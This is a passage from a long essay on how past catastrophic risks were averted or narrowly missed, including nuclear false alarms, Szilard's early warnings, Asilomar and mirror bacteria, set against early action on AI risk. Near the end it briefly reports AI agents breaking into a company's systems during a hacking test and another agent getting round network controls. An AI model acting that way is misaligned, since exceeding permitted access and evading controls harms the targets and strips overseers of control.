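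Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public statement, in 1997, he said nothing about his own part and avoided the subject of nuclear weapons. He said that a commander who dived in that state might never have questioned whether the planes were really attacking. The director of the Archive told reporters in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. That may be true, but the evidence is second-hand, and the claim holds only if Kennedy would have responded to a nuclear torpedo with nuclear war.

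According to Lewis and colleagues, the procedure for preventing a launch required three senior officers on B-59 to agree before anyone fired the nuclear torpedo, while the other three submarines required only two. But nobody had planned for the blocked stairway, and Arkhipov could have sailed on any of the four submarines.

On the same day, an American U-2 spy plane got lost near the North Pole and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased it, and the Americans sent two fighters to bring it home. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear-tipped missiles, which a pilot could physically fire by himself. Khrushchev later wrote to Kennedy that his forces could easily have taken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

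### The alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet launch. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm to President Carter in a memo included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, he wrote, officers at two other command posts had noticed that the picture made no sense. They also received some data directly from satellites and radars, which were working normally and showed no missiles. The officers dismissed the warning as false in less than six minutes and never convened the conference that would have brought in the president.

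In Brown's version, the procedure worked and nobody had to break a rule. Ten fighters still took off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though Carter wasn't on it.

Several details remain in dispute. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the false attack came from software that was meant for testing NORAD's computers and had somehow got into the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown told Carter that no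 nuclear forces had raised their alert. According to a later Archive posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", but by Brown's account everyone had agreed by then that it was false. Brown was defending a system he was responsible for, so his account calls for some caution.

The most famous part of the story, the phone calls to Carter's adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, may date from June 1980 rather than November 1979. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, writes in his memoirs that Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning in November 1979 and told that 250 missiles were coming, then 2,200. He was a minute from phoning Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. Lewis and colleagues tell nearly the same story about 3 June 1980. The June date seems to fit better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and was caused by a faulty chip that put 2s where there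 should have been zeros, which could easily produce a number like 2,200.

After the 1980 alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated how often the missile warning system gave false warnings. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted the conferences that officers held between January 1979 and June 1980 to discuss possible attacks.

| Type of conference | Number |
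|---|---|
| Routine, about signals that were clearly harmless or changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
| About a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment, with more senior officers | 4 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 |

The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, but Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argued that officers might have believed a false alarm if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. One of the four threat assessments did concern a real launch, when Soviet submarines fired four missiles for training in March 1980. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that tension was fairly low in November 1979, which made people sceptical of the warning, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan about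 six weeks later.

The false alarms also served as warnings. NORAD stopped its staff from connecting test computers to the main system without notice, and it installed a display showing what it was sending to other command posts. Bomber commanders told their duty officers to check NORAD's warnings against the sensors before sending crews to their planes. These were planned responses to a known fault, but they did not remove it. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

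### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was running the control centre near Moscow because he was covering another officer's shift. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and the system couldn't find the missiles' trails. It became clear that he was right fifteen to twenty minutes later. Petrov later explained that sunlight reflecting off American territory could trigger a false alarm.

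The computer sent its alerts to the Soviet General Staff automatically, Russia Matters reports, so Stanislav Petrov could hardly have disobeyed orders by keeping the alarm to himself, as he does in some retellings. But it was his job to judge whether the alerts were real, and the satellites had entered service the year before, when they weren't fully ready.

Historians can't know what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack, but at least three higher command centres would have assessed the warning before any decision. The Soviet Union had also built its forces mainly to survive an attack and then retaliate. Under its procedures, even a warning that everyone believed would have led at most to a preliminary order to prepare the missiles, and nobody would have launched them until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

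If the leaders had followed those procedures, Petrov's mistake would not have been enough to start a war, but they might not have. Earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the Soviet leadership seriously feared a surprise attack by NATO.

### What counts as luck

Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that complicated organisations have accidents their planners never imagined, and that officials then blame a chip or a technician instead of the organisation. Benoît Pelopidas, one of the Chatham House team, has warned that treating every safe outcome as proof of control makes people overconfident. Tertrais disagreed in *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), which reviewed dozens of alleged crises and technical incidents since 1945. He found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had, with rare exceptions, been careful, and that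 the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

Lewis and colleagues disagree with Tertrais partly about what "luck" means. They stress cases in which somebody prevented a disaster by ignoring the rules. Tertrais sees good decisions by careful people as a sign that control works. We can distinguish luck from control by calling a safe outcome lucky to the extent that it depended on something that nobody had arranged for safety and that could easily have gone the other way.

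One test is to imagine twenty other officers of the same rank and training, each in the position of the officer on duty. If nineteen would have made the same decision, the credit goes to whoever selected and trained them. If only ten would have, the outcome was largely luck. This holds whether or not the officer followed the rules.

Control seems to explain most of the outcome of the 1979 alarm, because officers at several command posts reached the same conclusion from separate data. Luck mattered mainly in the date. It seems to have mattered more in Petrov's decision. He was an engineer, and he later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, so one of them might well have confirmed the alarm. But several of his superiors would also have had to make the same mistake for a launch to follow. The outcome on B-59 seems to have depended most on luck, because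 nobody outside the submarine could have overruled a launch, and inside it much depended on who was standing on the tower.

One incident comes close to a real version of this test. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had a telephone signal to use if a Soviet attack was imminent. In November 1962 his British and American handlers both received it. Gervase Cowell, the British handler, guessed correctly that the Soviets had arrested Penkovsky and broken his code, so he told no one in London, although the rules required him to. The American handler passed the warning on, and his superiors made further checks. Neither response led to war, but anyone who knew only about Cowell could easily conclude that his disobedience had prevented one.

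### From near misses to a probability

Small risks from near misses add up, as they did for the ten hypothetical dangers that each had a 95 or 99 percent chance of a remedy. If each of *n* incidents has an independent chance *p* of leading to nuclear war, the chance of at least one war is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of war per incident | At least one war in 10 incidents | At least one war in 40 incidents |
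|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% |

Nobody knows how likely each near miss was to lead to nuclear war. The absence of war is weak evidence about that risk, partly because people can only count near misses in a world that survived them. If the thirteen Chatham House incidents each carried a 1 percent risk, the chance of surviving them all was 88 percent, and at 5 percent each it was 51 percent. Survival is therefore less than twice as likely under the lower figure, so someone who began by thinking 5 percent twice as plausible as 1 percent should still slightly prefer 5 percent.

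The figure therefore has to come from judging each incident step by step. Suppose two analysts agree that half of all duty officers in Petrov's place would have confirmed the attack. The first thinks there was then a 10 percent chance that the generals would have believed the report, and a 10 percent chance that the leaders would have launched, which gives a 0.5 percent chance of war. The second puts each of those two chances at a third, which gives almost 6 percent. If ten incidents each carried the same risk as Petrov's alarm, the chance of at least one war would be about 5 percent on the first analyst's estimate and about 44 percent on the second's.

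Even the American conferences, for which there are good counts, are consistent with a wide range of escalation rates. None of the 147 discussions of a possible threat led to a missile attack conference, which would have involved the president. If each discussion was equally likely to escalate, the rate was probably below 2 percent. But only four became threat assessments, and even if half of all threat assessments led to a missile attack conference, there would be a one in sixteen chance that none of these four did. These estimates cover only the chance of such a conference, which is still far from a war.

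One crisis can also outweigh all the false alarms. Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union in 1962 at "between one in three and even". *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler 2016) suggests that this may have been too pessimistic. But Kennedy did not know about the torpedo on B-59, and knowing would presumably have worried him more.

The incidents weren't independent. Three of the thirteen happened on 27 October 1962: the submarine, the stray U-2 and an alert of British bombers. They had a common cause, so counting them as three separate risks may exaggerate the total. But several alarms at once make each one more believable, and so more dangerous.

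Bennett notes that secrecy keeps any public list of close calls incomplete, so a better list could help establish a minimum for the risk. That minimum would be valid only if the listed incidents really were close. The Chatham House list includes the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, when Israel's defence minister reportedly proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. Rejecting bad proposals is an ordinary part of governing, and it would be odd to assign this episode the same risk as the B-59 incident.

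### Why so few countries have the bomb

In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that by 1970 there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four, and by 1975 fifteen or twenty. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, counts eight countries that have built the bomb since the United States did, leaving out South Africa, which built six and dismantled them around 1990.

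Kennedy had added "unless we are successful", so his forecast was conditional, and the low number doesn't show he was wrong. Governments did try to stop the spread. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the existing nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined, and very few members have built a bomb.

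That record makes the treaty look more effective than it is, because countries that don't want nuclear weapons have little reason not to sign. The same confounding makes levees and pandemic plans hard to judge. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for it by adjusting for how readily each government joins treaties in general, and still found that members were less likely to pursue a bomb. The adjustment can't capture everything a government privately wants, but the result is some evidence that the treaty has an effect.

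Individual cases suggest other causes as well. Taiwan worked towards a bomb after joining the treaty, and stopped because the United States, which it relied on for protection, insisted. American pressure also ended a South Korean programme in the 1970s. Sweden did serious research on a bomb but gave it up in the 1960s, partly because its governing party was divided and its armed forces preferred to spend the money on other things. Brazil and Argentina abandoned their nuclear rivalry and began inspecting each other's facilities in 1991, several years before either joined the treaty. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member of the treaty.

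The treaty and the alliances also reinforced each other. Inspectors found evidence that Washington could use to press its allies, and a government that gave up its own programme had less reason to fear that its neighbours would continue theirs. Dividing the credit between the treaty and the alliances would be as arbitrary as dividing it between the hypothetical vaccine and refrigerator. Planned responses probably explain a good part of the difference between Kennedy's twenty and the actual nine. The rest is because he was thinking about countries that could build a bomb, many of which never much wanted one.

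### The collapse almost nobody forecast

The danger of nuclear war fell sharply at the end of the 1980s because the Cold War ended, which hardly anyone had expected. The historian John Lewis Gaddis argued in 1992 that none of the main theories of international relations had predicted it. The CIA had reported for years that the Soviet economy was slowing, but it didn't clearly warn that the country might break up until shortly before it did. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik had asked in a 1970 essay whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984, though he expected a war with China to destroy it. His forecast, like H. G. Wells's forecast of the atomic bomb, gave governments nothing they could plan around.

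The Soviet collapse was an unanticipated development for Western governments, but Mikhail Gorbachev's part in it is harder to classify. He feared nuclear war and set out to make it less likely. In 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated almost 2,700 missiles, and in July 1991 he and George Bush agreed to deep cuts in long-range weapons. Both agreements were planned responses made before the Soviet Union ceased to exist that December. But Gorbachev did not intend his reforms to dissolve the country, and an American worried about nuclear war in 1980 could not have counted on Soviet leaders choosing someone like him.

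The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now, but this drop is a poor measure of how much safer people are. A war with 12,000 warheads could still kill an enormous number of people, and a smaller arsenal doesn't make a false alarm less likely. The political change at the end of the Cold War probably mattered more, since leaders who don't expect an attack have reason to doubt a warning of one.

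### Nunn and Lugar

The collapse of the Soviet Union also created a new danger. It had nearly 30,000 warheads in 1991, and its breakup left long-range nuclear missiles or bombers in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus as well as Russia. The pay of those guarding the weapons was losing its value, and nobody was certain who would control them.

Senator Sam Nunn had worried about the custody of nuclear weapons since 1974, when he visited American bases in Europe and, as Lewis and colleagues recount, learned that some of the weapons' guards were addicted to drugs. In November 1991 he tried to get Congress to set aside a billion dollars to help the Soviets, but gave up because voters wanted the money spent at home. He and Senator Richard Lugar then invited colleagues to hear Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist whose team had just finished a study of what might happen to the Soviet weapons. The Senate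 approved a smaller sum by 86 votes to 8, and the final law made $400 million available from the defence budget.

The money paid for safer railway cars, guarded storage, and the cutting up of missiles and submarines. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia. Over about twenty years the programme helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. A separate agreement turned 500 tons of Russian bomb-grade uranium into fuel for American power stations. It was based on an idea that the physicist Thomas Neff had published in a newspaper in October 1991.

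Nunn and Lugar did not foresee the opening, but they had a plan within months because people who already understood the weapons had begun studying the problem before the Soviet Union broke up. It is hard to say how much their programme achieved by itself. Russia would have scrapped many old missiles anyway, since it had agreed to and could not afford to maintain them. Ukraine also wanted security assurances and compensation for its uranium. But without American money, the work would surely have gone more slowly, at a time when the weapons were least secure.

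### After New START

The treaties that followed have mostly lapsed. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to keep the limits. Donald Trump called for a new and better treaty instead, and Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the Americans did.

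No treaty has replaced New START, so the American and Russian arsenals, which hold almost nine-tenths of the world's warheads, have no binding limits for the first time in more than thirty years. Both countries have warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles, and neither can now send inspectors to check whether the other has done so. China, which has refused to join talks about limits, had about 600 warheads in 2025 and was adding roughly 100 a year.

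## People who acted before a danger was widely accepted

Once the Soviet Union broke up, most experts could see the danger that Nunn and Lugar faced. It is harder to act when few experts believe in a danger, because the person acting has little evidence to show others and may be wrong. The physicist Leo Szilard is the standard example of someone who tried and was right. He was worrying about atomic bombs eleven years before anyone built one.

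### Leo Szilard and the chain reaction

Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, less than a year after Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as moonshine. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split more nuclei. If each nucleus sets off two others, about eighty rounds would split every atom in half a kilogram of uranium in around a millionth of a second. Nobody had discovered fission yet, so Szilard did not know that he needed uranium. But his amendments to the patent that summer covered the critical mass, below which the reaction dies out, and the possibility of an explosion, according to *Examples of early action on risks* by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence.

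The British War Office refused Szilard's request to keep the patent secret. The Admiralty agreed in February 1936, after he wrote that the process could lead to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace, says it is unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but the patent did neither. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad that he had not begun looking for a suitable element while he lived in Britain, because his work might have given Germany the bomb first.

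Chemists in Berlin discovered fission at the end of 1938. Szilard, by then in New York, asked other physicists to stop publishing results that could help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, refused to hold back a paper on how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. MIRI reports that several powers started weapons programmes because of his paper.

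Szilard had more success in the United States, where he persuaded many leading physicists and journal editors to withhold sensitive papers. One of these papers reported Enrico Fermi's measurement showing that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite would not work, so his colleagues relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Fermi's paper might have corrected this error, although some German scientists already suspected that purer graphite would work but thought it too expensive. MIRI concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

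### The letter to Roosevelt

Szilard also wanted the American government to start its own research. He and Einstein prepared a warning to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939) describes uranium as a possible new source of energy "in the immediate future". It also warns that one bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*). Although Einstein and Szilard foresaw the danger well, they suggested a boat because they wrongly thought such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft.

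Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt unofficially, took the letter to him on 11 October, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium. According to the Library of Congress (2020), the committee had recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for experiments by November, and it started with a grant of $6,000.

Historians disagree about how much the letter achieved. The Nuclear Museum calls it "vital", while MIRI finds that the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. The dates support MIRI's view, since Roosevelt approved substantial funding only in October 1941, after British scientists had calculated that a bomb would need just a few kilograms of the right kind of uranium and had pressed the Americans to act. The United States would probably have built a bomb without the letter,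 though perhaps a little later. Even a short delay could have mattered, since Japan surrendered within days of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Szilard helped to design the first reactor, which started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The Nuclear Museum credits him and the graphite suppliers with finding that traces of boron were spoiling the graphite.

Germany had by then given up on building a bomb during the war, but American investigators did not establish this until late 1944. The project continued although its original reason was gone. In 1945 Szilard, fearing what the Americans would do with the bomb, drafted a petition to President Truman for his fellow scientists to sign. He also went to Washington that May and tried unsuccessfully to persuade Robert Oppenheimer that the bomb should not be used on Japanese cities, as *The scientists, the statesmen, and the bomb* describes.

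Szilard was right about the physics, but Germany was not as close to a bomb as he feared. His response made sense given what he knew in 1939, when German physics was among the best in the world. It was meant to reduce the risk that Germany alone would have the bomb, but it added to the risk of nuclear war in general.

### Looking for other people like Szilard

Some people had argued that preparing for advanced AI was unlikely to work, because it meant acting decades ahead on a complicated prediction with little chance to learn from mistakes. AI Impacts looked for past cases to find out whether anyone had succeeded under such conditions. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), one researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, some of which counted much more than others. A high score meant that a case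 resembled this kind of effort.

| What raised the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| People acted many years before the threat | 20 |
| They got little feedback on whether their solution worked | 10 |
| The solution depended on a complicated prediction | 5 |
| The threat was new | 3 |
| The threat was severe | 2 |
| Few other scientists were concerned | 2 |
| The solution was useless for anything else | 2 |

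The average score was 5.6. None of the leads scored higher than Szilard, whom Korzekwa gave 7.24 for comparison. Antibiotic resistance came closest at 7.11, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty scored 6.14. The lowest-scoring lead was the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States.

These scores are very rough. Korzekwa also gave a low and a high estimate for each case, and the high one was on average 80 percent larger. More than half the cases would have scored above Szilard on their high estimates, so the order near the top means little.

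The antibiotic resistance case also seems to rest on a mistake. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little penicillin would breed resistant microbes. AI Impacts dates this warning to more than 20 years before the first documented cases of resistance. But doctors had reported resistant staphylococci by 1942, and these bacteria were common in some London hospitals before the end of the decade. On AI Impacts' scale for earliness, acting 20 years ahead scores 9.6 and acting with no lead time scores 2.75. If Korzekwa credited Fleming with 20 years, correcting this would lower the case's overall score from 7.11 to about 4.

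The cases differed most from the usual picture of AI risk on lack of feedback, where they averaged 3.8 and none scored above 7. Even the Swiss, who built mountain fortifications against an invasion that never came, could see which equipment worked in other countries' wars. AI Impacts suggests that planners may nearly always find some way to learn as they go, in which case people working on AI can expect to as well, or that AI may be an unusual problem.

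The survey cannot show whether early action tends to fail or whether people rarely try it. Suppose a search finds five early efforts that worked. If people made only ten such efforts in the past century, half succeeded, and acting early looks worthwhile. If they made five hundred, one in a hundred succeeded. To tell which is true, we would need to count the failures, and it is hard in half an hour to find efforts that failed unnoticed or addressed a danger that never arrived. The scores don't help, because they measure how early and difficult an effort was, not whether it worked.

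### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

The survey's other comparison case was the 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, which scored 5.70. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) gives a detailed account. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined other DNA to DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. The laboratory planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if the bacteria got out, and Berg decided not to go ahead.

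A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists who heard him were excited and then alarmed, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee. In July 1974 the committee asked researchers around the world to stop certain experiments voluntarily, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

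About seven months later the conference replaced the moratorium with safety rules. Scientists would do riskier experiments in more secure laboratories, using bacteria bred to be too weak to survive outside, and would postpone the most dangerous experiments. James Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen voted against the document. The National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. Officials relaxed the rules over the years.

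The danger seems to have been close to nonexistent, like the danger of igniting the atmosphere that had worried physicists, so the moratorium did not prevent a catastrophe. Researchers later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, which made the new combinations less strange than people had feared, and altered bacteria usually turned out to be weak. That does not make the moratorium a mistake, because someone who thinks there is a 2 percent chance of a deadly epidemic can reasonably pause for a few months while expecting the pause to prove unnecessary. Scientists still disagree about whether their colleagues in 1975 should have known better, but Grace found no strong argument for safety that those colleagues had overlooked.

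It's less certain that the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria were hardier than their makers believed. Grace imagines that organisms escape about once a month and that precautions halve the rate. This would halve the harm if the organisms caused stomach aches, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, it would only delay that by about a month. She also doubts that the scientists would have closed down a large field on moderate evidence of danger, because many of them wanted to continue their experiments and avoid government regulation.

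Asilomar had a useful side effect. Researchers had been moving into the field with no training in handling microbes, and the new rules forced them to learn. But the meeting also encouraged scientists to equate safety with keeping organisms inside a laboratory. Marken criticises this habit in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* because it doesn't help with organisms meant for release, such as modified crops.

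Asilomar also didn't address dangers as far in advance as Szilard did. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The participants were about to do the experiments themselves. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021) looked for other cases where scientists or companies restrained themselves, and found six. Such efforts seemed more likely when the risk was prominent, the field was small, the government might otherwise step in, and journals and well-known scientists supported them. Szilard could write personally to most of the people who mattered in nuclear physics. Companies that sell synthetic DNA agreed to screen their orders when four of them had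 80 percent of the market. Governments usually made the voluntary rules official afterwards.

These factors are plausible, but six cases can't establish them, especially when several come from biology. Szilard's campaign had no threat of regulation behind it. A field's small size helps only early on, because a successful technology attracts more researchers and money every year.

### When a smaller disaster does the persuading

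People who can't convince others of a danger sometimes expect them to take it seriously after a smaller disaster. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper about global rules for AI, argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. In 2025, The Option Space, a newsletter about AI and international agreements, tested a related idea by reviewing whether well-known warning events had led to treaties. The review covered the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the ozone hole, and outbreaks of SARS, Ebola and Covid-19.

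Chernobyl produced the fastest agreement. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Within five months governments had adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping affected countries afterwards. They could act this quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had the Soviet Union as a member and employed people who could draft a treaty. It had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

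The smaller accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, seven years before Chernobyl, led to no treaty because its effects stayed within one country. But American power companies responded by creating an institute to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl, operators around the world copied it.

The newsletter The Option Space concludes that a warning event is more likely to produce an agreement when five conditions hold: a suitable institution exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and somebody has a solution ready. These conditions fit Chernobyl very well, perhaps because they come from the same few cases they explain. The ozone hole fits less well than the newsletter suggests, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled the cause or companies had substitutes ready.

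AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) covers more industries, including some where people drew conclusions that had little to do with the event. The table combines cases from both sources.

| Event | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | Stricter American rules, no treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths and perhaps thousands of later cancers | Two treaties in five months |
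| Mad cow disease, 1995 | A fatal brain disease spread from cattle to people | More opposition in Europe to genetically modified crops, which had not caused it |
| SARS, 2003 | An epidemic that health workers contained in four months | Governments revised existing health regulations |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Too few radiation deaths to detect | A non-binding plan, and Germany decided to close its reactors |
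| Covid-19, from 2019 | Millions of deaths | A pandemic treaty in 2025, without the United States or powers of enforcement |

The size of the response has little to do with the size of the harm. Covid-19 killed far more people than everything else in the table, but countries took more than three years to negotiate a fairly weak treaty. One obstacle was disagreement about where the virus came from. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that this is common with pandemics, and that we still don't know where the 1918 flu began.

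People also have to agree that an event was a warning. Gwern Branwen, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because what alarms one person looks to another like a minor fault that is easy to fix.

Competitors may change little in response to a warning, even if they all accept it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build advanced AI in which a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally. Suppose a company would gain 50 from winning and lose 100 in a disaster, whoever caused it. If an accident convinces the company that it would actually lose 1,000, both racing and holding back look much worse, but racing is still 50 better. This result assumes that one competitor's restraint doesn't make a disaster less likely. Under that assumption, an accident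 helps only if it leads governments to change what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for example by making them pay for the damage.

### Muehlhauser's question

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser asked whether the world's political and business leaders would handle the arrival of human-level AI well without special efforts by people already worried about it. The hopeful argument was that visible signs would come first and leaders would act on them, as they had when they funded surveys of dangerous asteroids. Muehlhauser replied that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, that the chance of no visible signs was above 10 percent, and that the safety measures would probably be inadequate. He gave his own answer, "probably not", in *Elites and AI*, a follow-up that collected other people's opinions.

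Muehlhauser's worry that warning signs might not come has turned out to be wrong so far, but his worry about inadequate measures still looks reasonable. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered that its agents were responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) argues that the year's incidents exposed poor coordination among the organisations responsible, which had no agreed procedure like those used by emergency services. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and in September Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that it had dropped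 a planned release, a stronger reaction than Muehlhauser's pessimism would suggest. But another agent had got round OpenAI's network controls on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Governments have mostly relied on promises. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit explains in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

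### Mirror life

For some dangers, people cannot wait for a smaller disaster before acting. Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the mirror versions, which are promising as drugs because they are hard for the body's enzymes to break down. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of these mirror versions. Nobody has made one or yet knows how to.

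In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that people should not try to make mirror cells. Some of them, including Adamala, had been interested in making them.

1. The immune system recognises and destroys bacteria using molecules that fit theirs, and many of these would not fit a mirror bacterium.
2. The viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria would mostly be unable to attack it, for the same reason.
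3. It could not digest much ordinary food, but it could live on nutrients that are the same in both forms, such as glycerol.
4. It might therefore spread through soil and water and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, with little to stop it.

The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and asked funders not to support any attempt to create one. They published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article so that other scientists could look for mistakes.

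The response came faster than the one Szilard got. Scientists discussed the warning at Asilomar in February 2025, at a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, and met again in Paris and Manchester that year. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror cells. None of this binds laboratories, however. In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said in its Doomsday Clock statement that the world still had no plan for the risk.

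Some scientists think the alarm is premature. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes at Westlake University in China, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror bacterium is far beyond what chemists can make, and that broad restrictions would hold back useful work on mirror molecules. Others doubt that such a bacterium could get enough nutrients, or expect that the immune system would detect it.

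The two sides are closer than this suggests, since hardly anyone is asking for permission to build a mirror bacterium. They disagree mostly about how far research toward one should go. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would let companies make mirror drugs much more cheaply, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make. Banning the cell would mean giving up almost nothing today, but extending the ban to the ribosome would mean giving up medicines to prevent something that may be impossible or harmless.

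Researchers can settle part of the dispute safely by exposing immune cells to individual mirror molecules, which gives them some of the feedback that AI Impacts found in most of its cases. It also helps that their field is small and has no known rival programme. Szilard was worried about a war and tried to keep his idea secret. Adamala's group published theirs, so other scientists can check it more easily, but anyone who might want such a weapon can also learn that it may be possible.

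## Whether the record carries over to sudden extinction

Adamala's group wants work on mirror bacteria to stop before anyone makes one, because the first escape may leave nobody to learn from it. In most of the earlier cases, people could survive some failures. Two of Bosch's steel tubes burst before he found a design that worked, and WHO gave up on eradicating malaria while its campaign against smallpox went on. How people averted past disasters might be a poor guide to a danger that allows no failures.

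### Learning from errors

Bostrom argued in 2002 that existential risks can't be managed the way people usually manage danger, by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time. "There is no opportunity to learn from errors," he wrote. Our habits and institutions developed in response to dangers such as poisonous food, car accidents and influenza, which struck repeatedly and always left most people alive.

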